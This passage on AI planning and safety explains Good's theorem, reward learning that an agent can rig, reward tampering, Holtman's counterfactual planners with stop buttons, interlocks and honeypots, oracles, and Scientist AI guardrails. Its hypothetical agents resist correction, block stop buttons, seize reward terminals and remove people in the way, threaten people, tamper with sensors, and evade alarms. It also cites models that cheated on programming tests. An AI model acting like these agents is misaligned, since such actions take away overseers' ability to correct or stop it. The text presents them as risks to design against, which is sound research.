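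*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any procedure that a system can run to improve its future performance. Such a procedure could change the software around the model and leave the weights alone, and the definition would also cover an agent that saves notes for itself. In practice, both this study and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

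### Notes for a later session

Suppose a language model helps run the delivery robot. On Thursday it concludes from the traffic forecast that the bridge will probably be blocked the next day, and saves the line "Bridge blocked on Friday". On Friday the software loads this line into a new context. Nothing in the line shows that it was a prediction, so the model may treat it as a report from someone who had seen the bridge. This would be the kind of self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, spread over two sessions.

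A better note would read "Predicted on Thursday from the traffic forecast; nobody has checked". None of the experiments above tested saved notes, but a loaded note is part of the context, so some of the results probably carry over. In Sutradhar and Roger's study, the original model's answers usually indicated when a fact came from its prompt. The same behaviour with notes would let a user see that a claim rests on one and ask about it. The results in *Shared Imagination* are less encouraging, because models that could recognise the invented paragraphs as fiction often answered as if the paragraphs were real.

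The label matters most if developers later use records of these sessions as training data. While the prediction is in a file, anyone who finds that the bridge was open can correct or delete the prediction. Once it has influenced the model's weights, it can't simply be deleted, and if it was plausible, even a clear label may not have stopped the model from learning it as fact. It is safer to check or remove such notes before training.

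## Should a planner imagine its own future learning?

Checking a prediction takes effort, so a planner needs to know in advance whether the result will be worth the effort. It can find out by simulating what it would believe after each possible result, without changing its actual beliefs.

Suppose our delivery robot can take a road that gives a reward of 6, or a bridge that gives 10 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. The robot gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it has to choose without knowing whether the bridge is open, it expects 5 from the bridge, so it takes the road and gets 6.

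Now suppose the robot can first look at a live picture of the bridge without losing any reward. It simulates both results. If the picture shows that the bridge is open, the robot will be certain it is open and cross, earning 10. If the picture shows that the bridge is closed, the robot will take the road and earn 6. Looking first therefore earns 8 on average, which is 2 more than choosing without looking.

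The robot's real probability stays at one half during this calculation, but the simulated robot has to update its probability after seeing each picture. If it still gave the bridge an even chance, it would take the road whichever picture it saw, and looking would seem worthless.

As with the barometer, looking doesn't change the robot's expected probability. It helps because the robot can act differently depending on what it sees. Suppose the camera is foggy and right only 80 per cent of the time. After an "open" picture the bridge is worth 8, and after a "closed" one the robot takes the road for 6. The average is 7, so looking is worth 1 more than taking the road without looking. If the camera is right only 60 per cent of the time, the bridge is worth just 6 even after an "open" picture, the same as the road. Looking is then worth nothing, because the robot could take the road whatever it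 saw.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has a negative expected value. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

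We can see how the proof works by splitting each of the robot's expected payoffs into the part it earns when the bridge is open and the part it earns when the bridge is closed.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 5 |
| Take the road | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 6 |

A robot that chooses blind has to pick a whole row, and the best row gives 6. A robot that looks first can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 5 + 3 = 8. Picking the best entry in every column can never give less than the best row. In general, if U(a, e) is the expected utility of act a after result e, then

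Σₑ Pr(e) maxₐ U(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Pr(e) U(a, e).

The two sides are equal only if some act is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* examines the conditions under which the proof holds. Looking must not itself reduce the agent's utility or affect anything that the success of an act depends on. The agent must also expect to conditionalize on what it sees and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

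Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can still fail when observation is inexact. Suppose a woman can glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. She can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Without looking, she should buy neither, since each is worth 50 cents. But if she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so she buys "even" and loses. She likewise buys "odd" and loses when the hand is at an even number. If she can foresee this, she should refuse to look.

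The case assumes that she cannot tell exactly what she learned from her glance. If she knew that it had ruled out every position except 52, 53 and 54, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute this description of what she learns. The example is still useful for planners, which have to predict the beliefs they will actually form. A robot with faulty camera software will overvalue looking if it simulates itself as a perfect learner.

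### Planning to learn

Often there is no camera, and the robot can learn about the bridge only by driving to it. Suppose the bridge is clear on some unknown proportion of days, independently of the day before, and the robot starts with the Beta(2,2) belief it formed from its two real trips. Its first crossing has an expected payoff of 5, which is less than the road's. But if the bridge is clear, the robot's estimate of that proportion rises to 0.6, and after a second clear crossing to 0.67, which makes the bridge's expected payoff 6.67 a trip.

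The experiment is worthwhile only if enough trips remain. With six parcels to deliver, the robot should take the road every time. With seven, it should start with the bridge and switch to the road permanently if the results are poor. This raises the expected total only slightly, from 42 to about 42.17, but the gain grows with the number of parcels. A robot that left its own learning out of its simulations would value the bridge at 5 on every trip and never try it, even with a thousand parcels.

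This is an example of *Bayes-adaptive planning*. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe it as ordinary planning with a larger state, which includes what the agent has seen so far. Instead of "at the south end of the bridge", the state might be "at the south end of the bridge, after two clear crossings and one blocked one". If h is that history, s the physical state and a the action, the chance of reaching s′ next is

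Pr(s′ | s, a, h) = Σₘ Pr(m | h) × Pr(s′ | s, a, m),

where each m is a possible model of the world. (With infinitely many models, an integral replaces the sum.) The term Pr(m | h) is the belief the agent *would* have after history h, so the plan takes every imagined update into account. The best plan in this larger problem strikes the right balance between earning now and learning for later, judged by the agent's starting beliefs. If those are badly wrong, the plan may be too.

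The number of possible histories grows very quickly, and applying Bayes' rule at every imagined step takes a lot of computation. Guez and colleagues avoid these repeated updates with *root sampling*. At the start of each simulation, their program draws one model at random from the agent's current beliefs and uses it until the simulation ends.

This still accounts for the learning. Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be good, and clear on 80 per cent of days, or bad, and clear on 20 per cent. Of 1,000 simulations, about 500 use the good bridge and 500 the bad one. The first crossing is clear in about 400 of the good cases and 100 of the bad ones. So about 80 per cent of the simulations that reach the point "after one clear crossing" have a good bridge, which is the probability Bayes' rule would give. The values that the program stores for that point therefore reflect the updated belief,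 although the program never calculated the update.

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the lemma behind this, which requires the planner to choose its imagined actions without using its knowledge of which model it drew. If it used that knowledge, it would cross only in simulations with a good bridge, and it would have no reason to find out which bridge it had.

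*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes a search that needs only one belief update in total, whereas earlier methods needed many within each simulation. In tests on four standard problems, the program scored at least as well as its rivals. On the larger of two grids, it earned 32.7 on average, compared with 21.8 for the next best. Guez and colleagues also proved that with enough simulations, its plan approaches the best possible one.

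### When the goal is what will be learned

The robot can look at the bridge to learn whether it is open, and looking changes neither the bridge nor what counts as a good delivery. Some agents, however, are designed to learn their goal from people while already acting on what they have learned. If such an agent can foresee how its goal will change, it may steer the change towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

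Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this risk in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their framework, a learning process assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions once the agent's history is complete. The agent tries to maximise its reward as measured by whichever function it ends up with.

They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities Pr(R | μ), linking each environment μ to a reward function R, such that after every complete history h

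Pr(R | h) = Σ_μ Pr(R | μ) × Pr(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then affect only its evidence about μ. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the expected value of the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian cannot expect evidence to push her probability in a particular direction.

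The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking rewards are easier to get. If the parents are sure to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, and asking either one reveals the answer. But suppose the child knows her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". She can then choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask, so she asks her mother.

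She would do so even if asking her mother carried a penalty of 1, because she would get 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor if she asked her father. Yet the penalty makes asking her mother worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

They also trained simple agents on a grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, its reward function was an even mixture of the two possible reward functions, so it valued going straight for the money at 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which the agent could predict it would be given if it asked, the same trip was worth −0.1. Good's theorem does not apply here, because asking would have changed the reward function by which the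 agent judged its actions.

An agent can manipulate a learning process even if the process is unriggable. For example, a chess program might be set to play White and try to make White win if a coin lands heads, or play Black and try to make Black win if it lands tails. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the goals, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

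One remedy is to base the goal on something the agent cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour with telling it to maximise the one they *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the first case, the agent can write the reward function itself. In the second, it can still do so but gains nothing, because what it writes is not evidence of what the person would have written. However, designers must define such a process precisely in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

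### Judging the future by the present goal

Designers can also have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *current-RF optimization* and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. If Sₜ is the state and Rₜ the reward function at time t, an ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of Rₜ(Sₜ), while an agent of Schmidhuber's type, choosing at time k, tries to maximise the sum of Rₖ(Sₜ). The second agent gains nothing by arranging to have an easier goal later, because it doesn't use that later goal to evaluate its present choices.

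Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the mistake. Switches on the floor can also change the reward for each kind of object.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scores each state by the reward function in force at the time | Sets the switches to reward both objects, then collects both |
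| Scores by its present function and foresees the correction | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Scores by its present function and ignores the correction | Leaves the switches alone, walks past the user, and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user illustrates a possible drawback of the remedy. It predicts that after the correction it will collect diamonds, which is bad by its present standard, so it has an incentive to preserve that standard. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals for this reason.

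Everitt and colleagues deal with this by making the agent plan, at each step, as if it will keep pursuing its present goal, even if it has every reason to expect a correction to that goal. Since the correction makes no difference to the future the agent imagines, the agent has no reason to prevent it. Holtman uses a similar method for agents whose goal people can change through an input terminal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may behave this way naturally, because its updates assume that the agent will take the action with the highest stored value in the next state.

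This solution has drawbacks. The agent may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and, after the correction, another hour moving them out. It cannot prepare for even a predictable change of goal, so it may do damage that is bad by the standards of its next goal. It also has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether it matters more that the reward function is safe from accidents or that users can change it.

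Their argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that faithfully pursues its present goal can also behave badly if that goal is flawed.

The main alternative is to treat the intended goal as a fixed fact and people's instructions as evidence about it. Such an agent can prepare for several possible goals and has reason to learn which is right. In the *Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 model based on this idea by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI agent always defers to people because it is uncertain about their preferences. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a real agent might not defer, because it might not value learning or, even if it did, might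 not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Everitt and colleagues raise related concerns that an agent seeking information about its goal might interrogate the user forcefully, and that an agent that misjudges a correction as uninformative will ignore it.

One proposal is to combine the two approaches. The agent would learn about its goal from people and plan for what it might learn, but it would ignore the possibility that someone will change the learning process itself. If that process started to cause trouble, the users could replace it with one that returned the agent's current goal, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

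### Declining to update at all

An agent that ignores changes to its goal still lets observations of the world guide its choices. An agent using *updateless decision theory* goes further and follows the policy that was best by its original beliefs, whatever it has observed since. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where this theory and its rivals disagree. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. It now tells you truthfully that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected gain of $0. An updateless agent therefore pays, despite knowing that the coin landed tails. The main objection is that the coin has already landed, so paying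 loses $100 and cannot win the prize. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent using either causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. Defenders of paying reply that if, before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays on tails, you have to pay when tails comes up, but this will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes that are still possible.

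## How can an agent plan in a world it knows to be false?

Like an updateless agent, Holtman's counterfactual planner acts on an inaccurate picture of its situation, but its designers choose the inaccuracy to make the agent safer.

The designs are for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at solving problems in general. Holtman expects any goal that people write for such a system to be slightly wrong, and a powerful agent could do serious harm while achieving that goal perfectly, so people would need a way to stop the agent or correct its goal. An ordinary planner may resist because it can predict that being stopped or corrected will reduce its reward. A counterfactual planner makes its plans in a world where neither reduces its reward.

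### Two diagrams

Holtman specifies each agent with two diagrams. The agent acts in the *learning world*, which may be the real world. There, the agent's state and action lead to the next state, and each step adds an entry to the evidence record. The *planning world* is a new model that the agent builds at every time step. It starts from the agent's present state, uses the learned prediction function L to project what would follow from each action, and scores the results with a reward function R.

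The simplest agent, the *factual planner*, connects the two worlds like this:

π(o, s) = πₚ*(s), where L = ℒ(o).

Here o is the agent's record, s is its current state, and πₚ* is the best policy in the planning world p. The agent learns L from its record, uses L to build p, finds the best policy in p, and takes the action that policy gives for its current state.

Only the chosen action leaves the planning world. The agent performs it in the learning world, and what happens next goes into the record. Nothing in the definition copies a planned state into o, so the agent could simulate ten thousand crossings of a bridge without changing L. This is a formal version of quarantine that, unlike the robot's notes, doesn't rely on labels that can get lost.

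As with MuZero, planning still influences which real outcomes the agent records. One variant of the factual planner therefore sometimes takes a random action, so that it also records outcomes its plans would not have led to.

The definition also keeps learning separate from reward. Holtman calls a learning system *reasonable* if L eventually becomes a good enough approximation of how the learning world behaves, and the test for this does not use R. Designers can therefore put something false into the planning world without making the agent a worse learner. Only the designers know that this world is false. The agent's software combines a part it learned with a part they wrote, and it never compares the result with reality.

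### A short horizon and a stop button

The simplest false assumption an agent can plan with is that the world will end soon. Holtman's short-horizon agent plans only N steps ahead, as if the world ended then, although it will keep acting indefinitely. For example, a factory agent could stop production for 20 days to build a machine that would double its output. If it plans only 10 days ahead, it counts the lost production but not the later gain, so it never starts building, however many years it runs.

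A short-sighted agent has no long-term schemes for its overseers to detect, and mistakes in its reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit this short-sightedness if they ever had to fight the agent.

Another agent has three safety interlocks, which stop it if someone presses a button, if it has run for longer than a set time, or if the reward it expects in its planning world exceeds a limit, U_max. Holtman treats this expected reward as a measure of the agent's power, so the third interlock is meant to stop an agent whose abilities are growing faster than people can react. Once an interlock triggers, the agent does nothing from then on.

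The planning world leaves out all three interlocks. Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips a day, has ten days left, and predicts that someone will press the button at the end of the second day. It could spend the first day blocking the button. A factual planner whose model includes the interlock expects 90 clips if it blocks the button and 20 if it doesn't, so it blocks the button. Holtman's agent also predicts the press, but in its planning world it keeps working afterwards. It expects 90 clips if it blocks the button and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone. In the real world, it stops after making 20.

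Holtman distinguishes the real agent from the agent in the planning world. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function R, and in that world the interlocks are not in the way. He therefore answers that the two agents are being confused when someone objects that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see the interlocks blocking its reward and remove them. If we insist on giving the real agent a reward function too, we can say that it gets 1 point for taking the action its definition prescribes and 0 for any other, which makes its behaviour perfectly rational.

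That answers the charge of irrationality, but only because any behaviour is rational under some reward function. The design's safety depends on whether engineers can build a system that really has this structure and keeps it.

### Ten paperclips or an enormous number

Stopping an agent is drastic, so Holtman also describes agents with an input terminal through which people can replace the reward function. For example, owners who want to make people happy might first reward the agent for the number of smiling humans. If the agent starts handing out drugs that make people smile, the owners can enter a new function that does not count those smiles.

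The terminal creates a new danger if the agent scores each future step by whatever function the terminal contains at that time. Suppose the present function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal unchanged, or it can make none and enter a function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step.

| Action | Reward now | Next reward for the factual agent | Next reward for the counterfactual agent |
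|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Enter the new function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | At most 10 |

The factual agent enters the new function. It would try to do so even if people were guarding the terminal and it had only a 1 per cent chance of beating them, because 1 per cent of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is 10⁹⁹⁹⁸. Holtman concludes that such an agent has a very strong incentive to seize the terminal as soon as possible and remove anyone in its way.

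The counterfactual agent plans as if the function now in the terminal will score every future step. It would lose 10 paperclips and gain nothing by entering the new function, so it makes the paperclips. Everitt and colleagues analysed much the same idea, in which the current reward function scores the future.

People can still correct the counterfactual agent. If they enter a function that rewards staples, the agent builds its next planning world around staples and starts making them. Until then, it ignores the change when planning, even if it can see someone typing.

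### Indifference

Holtman calls an agent *indifferent* to a feature of its planning world if the best reward the agent can expect stays the same no matter what rule we substitute for the one that determines that feature. The counterfactual agent is indifferent to the future terminal signal because it would expect the same reward whether the signal switched to staples, stayed on paperclips or became random.

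A diagram can show this without any calculation. A feature is on a *path to value* if a chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions through that feature to a reward. The agent is indifferent to any feature that its decisions can affect but that is not on a path to value. In the factual agent's diagram, arrows lead from its action to the future signal and from that signal to a future reward. Holtman redraws the arrows into future rewards so that they start from the present signal, so the future signal is no longer on a path to value.

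Designers can use the same method for other features. They draw a planning world that projects the real one, find every path to value that runs through the feature, and delete or redirect arrows until no such path remains. This is always possible, because deleting all the rewards makes an agent indifferent to everything. The hard part is removing the unwanted paths while keeping the agent useful.

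In 2020 Holtman had described an agent that behaves exactly like the one with the counterfactual terminal. Its reward function had a complicated balancing term, and he needed dense proofs to show that the agent was safe in certain respects. The diagrams make the same properties visible at a glance.

### What can still go wrong

An agent that is indifferent to its terminal's signal has no reason to tamper with the signal or to look after the terminal. It could still benefit from melting the terminal down for paperclips or using it for spare parts. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap close by, so that the agent always has an easier source. The designers have to set this up in the real world and rely on the agent's learning system to project the arrangement into the planning world.

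The agent may also have an indirect reason to control its stop button, even though the button doesn't affect the agent in the planning world. It might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The people in that world are modeled on real people, so they may take the threat more seriously if the agent has already blocked the button.

If the overseers always reach the button first in the planning world, the agent gains nothing by trying. If the plan looks very likely to succeed, the expected reward may exceed U_max, in which case the agent stops before taking the first step. Holtman says the agent is unsafe between these cases, when the plan is good enough to be its best option but not good enough to push the expected reward above U_max.

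The learning system may also fail. If L wrongly predicts that a heavy load will clear a control cabinet, the best plan in the planning world may smash the interlock in the real one. A high benchmark score would not rule this out. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that we cannot infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, and that errors can persist through later updates. Random exploration is another risk, because a random movement could damage the interlock.

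Holtman proposes partial remedies for this kind of damage. An agent that gets its reward from a sensor that counts paperclips may prefer to tamper with the sensor, so he caps the reward for each step at, say, 5,000. This limits the total reward the agent can expect from tampering to some amount B. Alarms around the sensor and the agent's computer add a penalty of 200 × B for any intrusion they detect. Even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the alarms then has an expected penalty of about 2B, twice the most it could gain. The agent also suspends random exploration while an alarm sounds.

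In case the agent finds an easy way to fool the alarms, Holtman suggests a honeypot: a button that gives more reward than any other kind of tampering and has weaker penalties around it. An agent that can get past the alarms will press this button first, which triggers an interlock. The trap works because the planning world leaves the interlock out. An agent that foresaw the interlock would disable it before pressing the button.

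The falsehood itself can cause trouble. In simulations of Holtman's earlier agent, the people in the planning world ended up attacking the agent because their terminal did not work. The real agent may then prepare for an attack that real people have no reason to make. Holtman warns that giving the imaginary people stronger weapons to deter the agent from fighting could make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

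He leaves one problem unsolved. The agent might build a second, more capable agent to help it. It would have no reason to give the helper interlocks, since they would not increase its own reward in the planning world. The limit on expected reward counts the power of both agents together, and it may stop the first before the second is ready. But stopping the first agent does not stop a helper that is already running.

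None of Holtman's measures is meant to reduce the risk to zero. He thinks designers should combine several, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world, and a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

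With some small probability, an *erasure* takes place. The system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle automatically for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it does best by giving the expected value of F in an erasure. It gains nothing from an answer that manipulates its readers, even one that would persuade them to set it free.

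Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's forecasts. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast. So if a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecast 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

They trained a small neural network only on the erasures. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on the forecasts that people read, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the forecasts that people read would instead forecast 10.5 for the same company. That forecast would come true, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5, but investors would learn less from it about the company than about the oracle's influence.

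*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates the same point with a diagram containing two copies of the world. The oracle's reward depends on the copy in which nobody reads its answer, so it has no incentive to influence the copy in which people do.

The design works only if the system can check the answer automatically, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment during an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

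Holtman erases answers only in the planning world. His oracle plans as if people always saw a blank screen, then shows them its answer in the real world. Nobody has to throw away real answers, but the record now contains no examples of what people do when they see a blank screen. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which was as uninformative about this one as a blank screen would be. His oracle has to extrapolate from those occasions, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's can check its predictions directly because its answers sometimes do go unread.

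Armstrong has been cautious about oracles in general. He co-wrote *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020), which proposes practising with oracles that advise chess players. He and his colleagues call the oracle approach "only moderately promising" and expect it to work for a short time at best.

### Training a policy inside the false world

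Holtman's agents plan again before every action, whereas many real systems train a policy and then run it. He notes that designers could in theory train a model-free agent to copy any of his planners by rewarding it whenever it took the planner's action, though training might take impractically long. He expects more specific changes to work better, and considers them very straightforward for the agent with interlocks.

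Engineers could, for instance, train a policy in a simulator where the stop button does nothing, then install it in a machine where separate software stops the machine when the button is pressed. The agent's record of evidence would contain nothing false, but the policy would now rest on a false assumption, which later training could remove. If the agent keeps learning from the total reward it actually collects, runs in which someone pressed the button will score badly, and training will favour behaviour that keeps people from pressing it. Q-learning is less prone to this problem because its updates assume the agent takes the best next action, but that helps only if the agent's state does not record that the machine has stopped. In general, engineers would have to leave the stopped steps out of the training data or score them as if the agent had carried on.

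The input terminal is harder to reproduce in a trained policy. A planner builds a new planning world as soon as someone enters a new reward function. A policy trained to make paperclips still makes them after its owners have switched to staples, just as the trained robot in the depot drove up to the closed shutter. Designers could train a single policy on many reward functions and give it the current one as an input, but it would have to work for functions it wasn't trained on.

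Training can also produce a policy that does the right thing in the false world for the wrong reason. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Similarly, a policy trained with a stop button that doesn't work might learn to ignore the button, or it might learn to remove anything in its path, including an overseer on the way to press it. Its behaviour in training might not show which of these it had learned.

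I think the idea can survive training if the falsehood is simple and fixed and a separate mechanism enforces the truth. It is much less secure when the false world must keep changing to match people's instructions.

### When there is no separate model to edit

Holtman's agents do not require engineers to find the stop button inside a large neural network and remove it, so the common objection that engineers cannot do this does not apply. The network L only has to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The falsehood is in the software around L, which sets the available actions and how they are scored. L can be almost a black box, as long as the reward function can read the predicted sensor signals.

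The objection can return in another form, because L might learn about the agent as well as its environment. Suppose our delivery robot has braked at every red light. A prediction function could fit the whole record by learning that the robot stops at red lights, without using the brake command. When the planner uses this function to evaluate driving through a red light, the function predicts that the robot will stop. It has in effect learned the robot's own software, so if that software includes an interlock, the planning world includes the interlock again.

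To prevent this, Holtman relies on the fact that learning systems tend to select the more compact of two functions that fit the record equally well, and on random exploration, which supplies cases in which the agent departed from its policy. With traffic lights, such exploration means occasionally driving through a red one, so designers would want to do it in a simulator or on an empty road.

All this assumes that the planner has L as a separate part. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied does not. Even if general agents do have world models, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) claims, engineers cannot easily replace a model that is spread through the same weights as the policy. A language model raises the same difficulty. Developers can prompt it to plan as if nobody will ever switch it off, but the model still has to interpret that instruction, as it does any other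 text. They could instead use the language model only to predict outcomes and let ordinary software do the planning. That would restore Holtman's structure, but the software would have to run a search before every action.

Another objection is that false beliefs are hard to combine with general intelligence. A system that plans well enough to run a factory can presumably also work out what its stop button does, and making it more capable might lead it to act on the truth, whatever its designers intended. A defender can reply that nothing in Holtman's agent compares the planning world with the agent's own hardware, and that the falsehood is in a part of the program that learning does not change. This is a good reply for an agent built to his specification, but it gives no reason to expect the same separation in a large network trained as a single system.

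There is little evidence on these points. Holtman's case in *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) rests on definitions, diagrams and simulations of his equivalent earlier agent. Holtman also presented the designs in five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The forum's index shows a total of six comments on four of the posts and 20 on the fifth, which discusses what it means for an AI system to accept correction.

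### Scientist AI

Instead of an agent, Bengio and colleagues propose building a *Scientist AI*, which explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes its two parts: a world model that forms theories to explain the data, and an inference engine that uses those theories to answer questions with explicit uncertainty. The long-term plan is to train both from scratch to approximate the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, possibly by sampling and weighting many candidate theories.

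Holtman's planner acts on a model that is deliberately wrong in one respect, whereas a Scientist AI should have the most accurate model it can get. A Scientist AI would consider false worlds only as suppositions, for example when someone asks what would happen if another AI system carried out a certain plan.

It could then serve as a *guardrail*, a check on what an agent may do. People can never write down exactly what counts as harm, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes blocking any action that is too likely to violate the safety rules under at least one plausible interpretation. With a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block a software patch that has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm on one reading of the rules and a 3 per cent chance on another.

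Bengio has also written, in a passage quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), that the length of such a system's leading theories limits how much information it needs from the real world. A short theory can have countless consequences, but the system can work them out by computation. The same paper proposes an "Engineer AI", which would design devices and prove them safe, and methods other than AI would check the proofs. But these proofs hold only if the world model is right, so the two proposals share many difficulties.

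*AI Safety* (2026) describes two features of how developers would train a Scientist AI. The first, "consequence-invariant training", should, as its name suggests, keep the system from learning to make predictions for their effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures had the same purpose. The second, "epistemic contextualisation", structures the training evidence, presumably so that the system can tell a fact from a report that someone asserted it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that attaching a warning to a document won't be enough to teach this distinction.

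*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a Scientist AI could also invent examples for training a narrow AI system, on a subject chosen so that the system learns nothing about hacking or persuasion. The narrow system would lack the knowledge to escape human control on its own, although several such systems with complementary skills might still cooperate to escape.

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would face a problem like the one with Holtman's blank screens. It has to predict what an action would do if the agent took it, but nobody then takes the actions it rates as dangerous. Its record may therefore never contain the evidence that it was wrong to block a harmless type of action. An accident would reveal that it was wrong to approve a dangerous one. *AI Safety* recommends combining the system with independent verification and operational controls. Testing some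 of the blocked actions under controlled conditions would be one way to get the missing evidence.

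## Is it safer for an AI system to plan in imagination or to train in it?

In a simulation, engineers can see what a dangerous action would do without anyone getting hurt. An AI system can use the simulation to plan its next action or to train the policy that will choose later ones. Errors in the simulation can undermine both uses. Planning leaves less to undo when something goes wrong, but a trained policy is easier to test before anyone relies on it.

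### What is left to undo

After engineers corrected both depot robots' models, the planning robot avoided the closed shutter immediately, but the trained robot needed more training first. Engineers may also have to find out what a trained policy learned from a faulty model. They can list the values that changed if the policy is a small table, but one round of training may slightly alter every weight in a neural network. It can also change the network's behaviour in situations the training never covered, as happened with the language models that learned to cheat on programming problems.

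Engineers can also restore a copy of the weights from before the training. That helps only if they know when the policy learned the fault, and it discards everything useful the policy has learned since. Further training on a corrected simulation can keep what was useful, but someone then has to check that the fault is gone.

The advantage of a trained policy is that engineers can test exactly what they will install. If a robot with a fixed policy makes 1,000 trial deliveries without an accident, in conditions like those it will meet later, its accident rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

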